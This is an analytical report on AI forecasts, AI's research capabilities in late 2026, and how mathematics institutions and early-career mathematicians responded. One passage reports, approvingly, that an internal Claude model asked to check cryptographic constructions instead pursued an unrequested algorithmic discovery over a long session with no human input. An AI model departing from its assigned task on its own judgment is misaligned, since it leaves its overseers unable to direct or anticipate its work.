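The leaders of AI companies can base their predictions partly on models they haven't released, but the broadest predictions are hard to score. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, according to MIT FutureTech. Almost any decade with some important discoveries could qualify. The table lists predictions that are somewhat more specific.

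| Made in | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Sam Altman of OpenAI: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Too early to judge |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of AI becoming powerful enough | The starting date is unclear |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Due soon, and not shown by any public model |
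| June 2025 | Altman: AI systems that can work out new insights, probably in 2026 | Met, at least in mathematics |
| October 2025 | Altman: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Altman: "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 | Open |

The prediction of an automated research intern is the best test so far, because it had a date. Altman called such an intern "plausible" in a livestream, according to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had succeeded in creating one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher days.

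That definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. According to OpenAI's own figures from November, its agents failed at more than half of tasks that take two to four hours, so an "intern" that sometimes finishes three days of work may still often fail at three-hour tasks. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company met its target roughly on time, but the target was much less demanding than "research intern" might suggest to a university that supervises human interns.

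The next target, March 2028, is harder to dismiss. The 16 months from November 2026 allow about 4.4 doublings at METR's latest rate. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 590 hours, or three and a half working months, but the three-hour horizon on OpenAI's own research would grow to only about 65 hours, or eight working days. An AI that completed half of its tasks of that length would be extremely useful, but most professors probably wouldn't call it a legitimate researcher. Before 2028, a funder should ask OpenAI which tasks the system will have to do and how reliably.

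### Mistakes in both directions

People have made overoptimistic forecasts about AI since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and the theorem took decades too. Simon and Newell were right about what computers would eventually do, but a university that stopped training mathematicians in 1958 would have made a lasting mistake. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was also harmfully optimistic.

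More recent optimists have been wrong by less. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher in August 2025, reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was somewhat faster than in the past, but without a large jump. The best model measured in late 2025 had a horizon of only about five hours, and models passed eight hours early in 2026.

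Other forecasts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on a set of competition problems. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the subject gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 and now prove new theorems.

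Even people who follow AI for a living can be wrong in both directions within weeks. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of it falling between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated that a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, so her original forecast looks better than her revision, though the comparison isn't quite fair because METR had changed the tasks.

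Optimists were wrong about radiology, which is a whole job, and pessimists were wrong about the Olympiad, which is a test with clear answers. Chess also has clear answers, but there the optimists were wrong, with forecasts about 30 years too early. These few famous examples can't show which mistake is more common, because people remember the most embarrassing forecasts. They do show that a forecaster's good reputation isn't enough to justify a very confident forecast about AI.

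### What a planner can infer

How soon a field should expect large changes depends mostly on how easily people can check its results. Mathematics and computing have the strongest trends and the fewest physical delays, so departments in those fields should already be planning for AI that can do months of technical work. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2031, after three of the four dates in the earlier table. The trends are a poorer guide to chemistry and biology, where slow experiments hold up research. In history and other fields where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, there is hardly any trend to extend.

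None of this evidence supports a single date for AI surpassing human researchers. The software trend doesn't measure research ability, the survey results depend on how the questions are worded, and OpenAI hasn't precisely defined its 2028 target. AI may surpass human researchers in some fields by the early 2030s, but in others it may take decades longer.

For most fields, it is also hard to defend putting the probability of this happening by the mid-2030s below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. The Olympiad forecasts show the danger of going too low, and Simon and Newell's show the danger of going too high. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it settles some decisions. By the earlier formula, a council should act even at 10 per cent if it thinks being unprepared would be more than nine times as bad as reorganising for nothing, and hold off even at 90 per cent if it thinks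 the reverse. Most councils will fall between these cases, and their decision will depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

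## What AI can and cannot do in research now

Whether AI is capable enough for planners to take into account depends heavily on the field. It has already done important research in mathematics, so planners there no longer need a forecast to know that it can. AI systems are much less reliable at running whole research projects on AI itself. In laboratory science, the main limit is often how long an experiment takes, which better reasoning can't change.

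### Six months in mathematics

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 12 June 2026) reported that the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and that top mathematicians were still better.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial function always has an inverse, and the model helped to find one that doesn't. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that people had verified the result by the next morning.

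The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a judgement about AI's limits may need revising. It is a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and many people considered it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, though it made progress on a related problem. By 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced a proof he had worked out with Claude.

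The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code so that a computer could check the proof. A mathematician reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 500 days to read it. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, a computer could verify a proof of that length long before anyone understood it.

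### How an AI refuted two standard assumptions

A result in theoretical computer science gives a clearer picture of what the AI did and what people did. It concerns two problems:

- **3SUM** is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers.
- **All-pairs shortest paths** is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* places.

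For decades, nobody managed to lower either exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. These reductions are enough because the assumptions ruled out any improvement in the exponents, however small. They make almost no practical difference. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the new method's overheads would probably outweigh that saving.

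Earlier researchers had already shown how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with *N* rows and *D* columns by one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives a product with *N*² entries. The new algorithm needs only some of these, at most *N*²/√*D*. There were two obvious ways to find them:

1. Calculate each wanted entry separately. Each takes about *D* steps, so the total is *D* × *N*²/√*D*, or *N*²√*D*.
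2. Calculate the whole product with a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. This takes slightly more than *N*² steps and produces many entries that nobody needs.

The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. It takes about *N*²/*D*⁰·⁰⁶³ steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product. This version works only if *D* is at most the eighteenth root of *N*, so it reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most about *N*⁰·⁰⁰³⁵. Converting 3SUM and shortest paths into matrix problems loses some of this saving, which is why the final improvements are so small.

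An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Nobody had asked it to refute either assumption, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

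Anthropic sent them the algorithm in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one part of the argument with known results, and showed that it could help solve other problems faster. Claude then checked the main results in Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month, so the idea doesn't seem to have been very hard for others to follow.

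The AI therefore had the decisive idea, and it also pursued a discovery more important than its original task. This is some evidence that AI can recognise a promising question. But one session is weak evidence of how often it does so, because companies have much more reason to publicise successful sessions than failed ones.

People still have plenty to decide. Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask which assumptions should replace the two that failed, and whether similar methods could speed up solutions to problems this algorithm doesn't affect.

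### A five-page counterexample

In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of the subspace's points inside it. For example, when a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis.

In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Mathematicians asked whether this was also true in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space important in physics. They considered only "bounded" operators, which can't stretch points by more than some fixed factor, and "closed" subspaces, which contain all their limit points.

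Experts had made mistakes on this problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew their paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general kind of space in the 1980s, also argued that the answer was yes, but Claude's five-page paper proves that it is no.

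The proof constructs an operator that has no invariant subspace. It starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces, each of which sends everything to zero when applied enough times. It then joins copies of these operators with small disturbances, on increasingly large spaces. The final operator is the limit of this process, and assuming that it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

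Claude drew on a construction from an OpenAI result about a related but easier question, which it read on 5 November while working on the problem. Claude's construction coupled the blocks that OpenAI's had kept separate. An internal model had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the theorem they meant. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked this by expanding the definitions in Anthropic's code, and found that they matched the Hilbert-space problem. Three separate proof checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered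 version.

The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step explanation for human readers. That would be far harder for the Riemann proof, which is about 50,000 times as long. The number of mathematicians needed to explain AI's results will therefore depend on how long and difficult the proofs are, as well as how many there are.

### A race that people haven't lost

AI has been less clearly successful in the search for complicated elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in whole numbers or fractions that generate all the others.

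In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. It took days to beat the record for the most complicated curve, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. People had needed 18 years to make the previous advance, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. By 17 October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, according to a social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

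In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column about mathematics and AI, presented the race to find elliptic curves of higher rank as evidence of AI's current limits. The record-breaking searches used AI but relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody has settled the deeper question of whether there is a limit to how high ranks can go.

A major discovery can still rely on existing techniques. The 3SUM algorithm uses a method from 1982, and Claude's invariant subspace proof drew on a construction only weeks old. A more important limit is that people had already stated these problems precisely and agreed that they mattered. Solving them is strong evidence that AI can answer mathematicians' questions, but much weaker evidence that it can choose which questions they should work on.

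### Research on AI itself

Research on AI should be one of the easiest kinds to automate from start to finish, because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. A system called The AI Scientist does every step. It proposes ideas, discards any that are too similar to published work, writes the code, runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews it.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues report submitting three of an AI system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored well enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned.

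No paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review before, but the standard was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They didn't edit the outputs, but they selected the most promising ones at each stage.

The system's papers scored higher when it used newer models, but an AI reviewer gave the scores. In a test on human papers from 2025, this reviewer accepted 52 per cent of those that the conference had rejected. The equivalent figure for human reviewers in an earlier experiment was 17 per cent. The AI reviewer was less likely than people to reject good papers, so its overall accuracy was similar. But leniency is a serious weakness if AI can produce papers almost without limit.

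*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FARS, a newer system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. It used an average of 114 million tokens per paper, about seven times as many as Claude produced in the 3SUM session. The comparison is rough because the FARS figure may include text that the system read, but it shows that the amount of computing is a poor guide to the value of the result.

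Kong and colleagues reviewed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that fully automated systems still didn't consistently meet the standards of major conferences. Promising ideas often looked weaker once someone implemented them. Code could also run without errors while carrying out the wrong algorithm, and a system that checked only whether the code ran might miss the mistake.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents on separate stages of research. The study gave the agents some of the information that human researchers had used for 152 papers, all selected by ICLR for talks in 2026, and compared the agents' work with a checklist of what the people had done. Each item earned 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match, and the final score was a weighted average.

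| Task | What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Earlier papers and a broad topic | 0.29 for the best idea per paper, 0.15 across all ideas |
| Plan the experiments | The human researchers' idea | 0.36 |
| Write the paper | The idea, the plan and the results | 0.65 |

The agents were much better at finding the general problem than at finding a method to solve it. Their best ideas fully matched 42 per cent of the checklist items about the problem, but only 12 per cent of those about the method. About 78 per cent of their ideas combined elements of the papers they had received. In a sample of 20 cases, 17 of the agents' ideas did this and none of the human ideas did.

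These scores probably understate what AI can do now. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because Si and colleagues needed one whose training data ended before the papers appeared. The test also measures similarity to human decisions rather than quality, so an agent that designed a better experiment would lose points. A low score doesn't necessarily mean an agent did badly, since two human teams that read the same papers would probably have different ideas too.

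The study is more useful for showing what human supervision adds. The agents scored higher when Si and colleagues gave them a narrower topic, and they scored much higher at writing up research than at deciding what to study. OpenAI similarly describes its automated "intern" as working on clearly specified tasks while people set the priorities. An AI laboratory can already hand a lot of coding and writing to AI, but it still has good reason to let people choose which ideas deserve expensive experiments.

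### Laboratories and clinics

AI has directed some laboratory experiments for years, including those run by King's robot Adam. More recently, researchers have used AI models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might help fight antibiotic-resistant infections. But Tomašev and colleagues still treat a fully automated cycle of discovery as a goal, and they expect physical testing to limit it.

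The effect of a physical delay is easy to calculate. Suppose a project needs *r* years of reasoning and *w* years of physical work, one after the other. If AI makes the reasoning *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

(*r* + *w*) / (*r*/*s* + *w*)

If AI speeds up only the reasoning in a research project, the whole project can become at most 1 + *r*/*w* times as fast, where *r* is the time originally spent on reasoning and *w* is the time spent on physical work. If a drug takes two years to identify and ten to test, even instant reasoning would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. A mathematical proof involves almost no physical work, so it has no comparable limit.

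Better reasoning could also reduce the amount of physical work. If AI improved the choice of drug candidates so that one in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each success. But each trial would take just as long. For example, a trial that measures five-year survival would still have to follow patients for five years.

Clinical trials also need volunteers, who could become harder to find if AI designs treatments for smaller groups of patients. Suppose a trial of an ordinary treatment needs 400 patients and hospitals can recruit 40 a month, so recruitment takes ten months. If a treatment were designed for only one in ten of those patients, hospitals could recruit four a month, and a trial of the same size would take more than eight years to fill.

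The targeted treatment might work better, and the trial would then need far fewer patients, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect size. If the effect were twice as large, 100 patients would be enough. But recruiting them would still take 25 months, more than twice as long as for the ordinary treatment.

AI can't avoid these delays by studying existing medical records. Patients who took a drug may have lived longer because the drug worked, or because doctors gave it to healthier people. A randomised trial can separate these explanations, while records alone usually can't. Simulations can help researchers rule out bad ideas, but they are often crude approximations of real cells and materials.

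The history of drug development is a reason not to expect too much from better computing. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite advances in computational drug design. By one estimate, the cost is $2.6 billion. Much of the increase comes from clinical trials, where recruiting and monitoring patients has become more expensive.

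Engineering can ease some physical limits on research. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and better robots could make other laboratory work much cheaper. Other limits are harder to ease. Testing an AI system's new theory of neutrinos might require a detector that takes years to build, and the test would have to compete with other scientists' experiments for time on it.

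The missing records that Bisht and colleagues describe may be quicker to fix than slow experiments, because laboratories could start sharing them now.

### One plan will not fit every field

The table summarises where AI and people are strongest and what mainly holds AI back.

| Field | AI is strongest at | People still lead in | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proving or refuting precisely stated claims | Choosing problems and explaining why long proofs work | Reasoning about what matters, and human values |
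| Theoretical computer science | Finding algorithms, including by adapting old ones | Deciding which assumptions and questions to pursue next | Reasoning about what matters |
| AI and software research | Writing code, running experiments and drafting papers | Choosing ideas and designing good tests of them | Reasoning |
| Biology, chemistry and materials science | Predicting structures and proposing candidates | Practical laboratory work and interpreting unclear results | Missing data and physical time |
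| Clinical medicine | Proposing treatments and finding patterns in records | Running trials and recruiting patients | Physical time |
| Particle physics and astronomy | Simulations and data analysis | Building and operating large instruments | Physical time |

A single plan for all of science would be wrong for some fields, whether it changed training now or waited. If a research council responded to the 3SUM result by halving doctoral places in every subject, biology would lose people who run experiments just as AI was producing more ideas for them to test. If the council instead waited for AI to transform biology before changing anything, it would keep training mathematicians as it did before AI's advances in mathematics in the second half of 2026.

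Mathematics needs funding for people who can explain AI's proofs and decide what to ask next, while biology needs funding for more laboratory capacity and better records. A council can fund both without knowing when AI will surpass human researchers.

Even a separate plan for each department could be too crude. A biologist who analyses existing data may have more in common with a software researcher than with a colleague who grows cells. A council could plan better by finding out how much time researchers on the projects it already funds spend reasoning and how much they spend waiting for physical results.

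## How long institutions take to change, and what happened in mathematics

A council that finds out how its researchers spend their time may still need years to act on it. This delay is central to the argument for rebuilding science early. Mathematics in 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of that argument, because AI reached the frontier there before it did in most other sciences. The argument holds up well for training and careers, but much less well for rules.

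### Lead times and AI's pace

The table compares some common lead times with METR's latest estimate of AI's pace, a doubling of time horizons every 3.6 months. The figures for grants, doctorates and tenure are American.

| Change | Lead time | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly conference changes its rules for the next meeting | Up to 1 year | 3 |
| A scientist applies for a research grant and gets the money | Up to 20 months | 6 |
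| A student completes a doctorate | About 6 years | 20 |
| A university changes whom it admits and sees the effect among its permanent staff | 12 to 14 years | 40 to 47 |
| CERN builds the Large Hadron Collider | Nearly 14 years | 46 |

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first beam went round in September 2008. This is an extreme case, because few laboratories need a 27-kilometre tunnel. But an ordinary permanent appointment can last even longer. A university that gives a 38-year-old tenure in 2027 may still employ that person in 2057.

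A mathematics department cannot predict by extrapolation what AI will be able to do by the end of a doctorate. Twenty doublings would multiply a time horizon by about a million, so 27 hours would become roughly 14,000 working years. At METR's average rate since 2019, 27 hours would become about 33 working years, and at one doubling a year it would become about ten months. An AI that can do ten months of work might leave plenty for a new mathematician to do. A horizon of 14,000 working years has no clear meaning, because nobody has ever done a task that long.

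The department still has to decide how many students to admit. If it admits the usual number in 2027 because it distrusts the forecasts, it is betting that there will be work for those students in mathematics in 2033.

It takes six years to change how many people finish a doctorate. But within a year, a department can rewrite an exam or start a new seminar to change what its current students learn. So the claim that universities can't adapt in time is much stronger for the number of students than for the content of their training.

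### Mathematics from February to November 2026

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, thought mathematics was fairly safe from AI. He hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) didn't disagree with him, but warned that the state of the art could change quickly. A few months earlier, its author would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, which was no longer true.

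Some mathematicians had already started to prepare. About 60 people from ten countries met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss machines in mathematical research, and a smaller group spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). According to the blog Silicon Reckoner, the drafting took a bit longer than expected because people with very different relations to AI had to agree on what it should cover. The group published the declaration on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement.

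The drafters wanted authors to disclose their use of AI and take full responsibility for their results. They asked mathematical societies to write rules for publishing and reviewing, and asked governments to fund computing that doesn't depend on companies. They also worried that students and early-career researchers would often suffer most.

AI then improved much faster than many mathematicians had expected. On 24 July Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told the field's largest congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Days earlier, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, soon after solving two other famous problems. Howlett (2026) points out in *The summer AI ate math* that a few months before, any one of these results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. In September mathematicians used AI to solve the first Millennium Prize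 problem in 20 years.

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that the aims of AI companies and of mathematics were severely misaligned. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept some human arguments that run to thousands of pages and that no one person can fully absorb.

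Five days later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They asked the Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day.

*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) is mainly about the danger to humanity, so it shouldn't count as a call to reorganise science, but it includes a useful estimate of how little warning mathematicians had. The signatories said that in three months the leading models had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. Green argues that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves, without relying on AI companies. The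 signatories also said they had no significant involvement with those companies, which makes them more credible witnesses than people with a product to sell.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

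Even the people closest to these events struggled to predict the next one. In October Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050, according to the Chinese outlet DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Alpöge announced the proof the following month, after about six weeks of work with Claude. A department that relied on Tao's estimate would have been wrong by more than two decades.

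### What institutions did

Mathematical institutions responded within weeks, but mostly with meetings and advice. The table lists some of the main responses.

| Who | When in 2026 | What they did | Did it change a rule or a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) | September and October | Held a summit on doctoral training and another on research | No, but departments can adopt some of the advice now |
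| Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist | September | Announced a journal for AI-assisted mathematics | Not yet |
| Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Mid-October | Started a scheme to fund workshops, checks of AI results and work on standards | Yes, $15 million |
| Royal Society | 29 October | Held a conference | No |
| German Mathematical Society | 13 November | Called for better conditions for young mathematicians | No |
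| AIM, a Dutch group for AI and mathematics | 27 November | Published a draft plan for discussion | No |

The Royal Society held its conference 43 days after the appeal. About 300 people filled its London headquarters and another 700 took part online, but Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that a conference was what the signatories had in mind. The Society published a summary of the meeting on 16 November. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), on the American blog Number 10, reprints the summary's introduction, which describes a range of views about how mathematicians might respond rather than a plan.

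The 32 participants in the second Harvard summit made more specific recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They recommend that universities change what they reward, accept more kinds of publication and give priority to students and early-career mathematicians. They say departments can follow some of their advice on hiring and reviewing immediately, though this may mean more work for staff at first. They left publication and undergraduate teaching for possible later meetings.

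Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest that when hiring, departments rely less on papers, which AI can now help anyone to produce, and more on talks, discussions, oral exams and mentoring. They also propose research laboratories in which students think together and learn to check AI's output. A department could try either idea within a year, and both would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

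But most departments hadn't adopted clear rules by late November, according to DeepTech. They hadn't settled how much AI an author may use, how a hiring committee should judge a result that AI helped produce, or whether students should focus on the basics or on keeping up with AI. Journals were slow too. In August, interest.co.nz described editors who were receiving large numbers of AI-written papers and still had to decide how to assess them.

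To say that mathematics changed its rules within months would therefore overstate what happened. Machine-learning conferences and NIH are better evidence that institutions can change that quickly, because they limited submissions soon after the volume became a problem. In mathematics, the obstacle seems to be getting people to agree, rather than the procedure for changing the rules.

Mathematicians disagree even about the general direction of change. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI, while Tao thinks that AI will change how people do mathematics and that they must let go of old assumptions about intellect. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) treats these as opposite extremes. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) calls on mathematicians to resist an AI takeover and on every department to form a committee on AI. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*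 (2026) argues that asking people to stop using AI won't settle anything, because tools as good as OpenAI's internal ones will soon be widely available.

The two papers also disagree about speed. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) warns that time is short and that mathematicians need to act quickly. *Transforming Mathematics* (2026) advises "Do not rush", partly because decisions about research also affect how schools and universities teach.

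Starting earlier wouldn't have removed these disagreements. A department that reorganised in 2024 would have had much less evidence than it has now when deciding whether to resist AI or embrace it.

### Advice written before the summer

The Leiden Declaration shows what people can usefully do before they know how good AI will become. It took eight months to draft, and at METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon would have grown more than fourfold in that time. The declaration described AI as it was in May 2026, and that description was out of date by the end of July.

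Their main recommendations held up better. Authors should still disclose their tools and answer for their results, however good the tools are. The drafters also told mathematical societies to prepare to get involved if someone announced a major result in an unconventional way, and such an announcement came within weeks.

But good advice doesn't help much if its audience can ignore it. The drafters wanted mathematicians to keep publishing results in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that OpenAI put its 722 papers in an online repository and that Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website. The drafters admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in AI companies' decisions.

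Before its October release, OpenAI took some advice from a new independent group on AI and mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems attempted, and rules for correcting and citing the papers. Mathematicians can therefore influence companies fairly quickly, at least when a company wants their approval.

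### The survey of early-career mathematicians

On 29 October, three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey of their peers. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, to help them write to its leaders about AI. People passed it on, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered, almost all of them before OpenAI's October release.

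The main question was whether respondents' probability of staying in academic mathematics after their doctorate or postdoc had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". The table gives the results from *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

| Subject | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Their chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9 per cent | About 9 per cent |
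| How easily they will get a tenure-track job | 76.3 per cent | 6.9 per cent |
| Their motivation to do research | 77 per cent | 10 per cent |

About 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to, and 56 per cent were undecided.

One respondent explained the fear about jobs with a calculation. A university could pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc, or give a professor $2,000 of AI computing. At those prices, the AI would be the better buy even if it did only a tenth as much useful work. The calculation leaves out teaching and the possibility that the postdoc might become the next professor, but a university under financial pressure might leave those out too.

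The survey can't show how many young mathematicians feel this way. The researchers say that people chose whether to take part and that the sample isn't representative. Most respondents were at American institutions, and someone worried about AI had more reason to answer. Nobody knows how many people the questionnaire reached, but if it reached 1,000 and everyone who ignored it felt no change, the share who thought they were less likely to stay would be about 19 per cent rather than 70.

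The main question also has limits that a better sample wouldn't fix. It measures the direction of a change but not its size, so a fall in someone's chance of staying from 90 per cent to 85 counts the same as a fall from 90 to 10. The wording doesn't mention AI, and American students had other reasons to worry, including the proposed cuts to federal science funding. Finally, people who say they may leave often stay.

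The survey is still useful as a warning, because it shows that well over 100 people at many universities became less confident about an academic career within a few months. A better survey would ask a random sample the same questions every year. In October, Hagen began collecting detailed answers from mathematicians of all ages through his *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026). He says it isn't meant to be a scientific survey, but he understood that others were planning one with social scientists.

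More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave the profession than only explain AI's proofs, according to DeepTech. Some also thought that funding for such work might not last, or that AI might take it over too. A funder could create 500 posts only for explaining proofs and find that many of the best candidates don't want them. Posts that combine explaining with original research would probably be easier to fill.

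The survey also found changes in behaviour that no institution had chosen. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work, because a colleague with a good AI model might solve the problem first. One research group shared a problem with a visitor, and they all agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later he emailed the group a complete proof generated by AI. Mathematicians have long relied on trust to share ideas freely, and a department can't restore that trust just by changing a rule.

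### What could wait and what couldn't

People could reasonably disagree about when mathematicians got their first reliable sign. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, was proving new theorems by early 2026, and began to solve famous problems in quick succession in July 2026. These dates came about 15, eight and three months before OpenAI's October release, and even the longest of these periods is only about a fifth of the time a doctorate takes.

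So a yearly conference that acted on the Olympiad result could have changed its rules before October 2026, and one that waited until July might have missed a meeting. But a university that responded to any of these signs by changing how many students it admitted would not change the number of new doctorates until the 2030s. The people who want to act early are right about this, whichever sign they think should have counted.

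But it isn't clear that forecasts would have helped. A student who finished a doctorate in 2026 probably started in about 2020, so a department that waited for a reliable sign of AI's progress would have changed its training too late. A department that relied on the forecasts available would probably have been misled, because the forecasts of AI's mathematical ability that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 were far too low and gave little reason to change.

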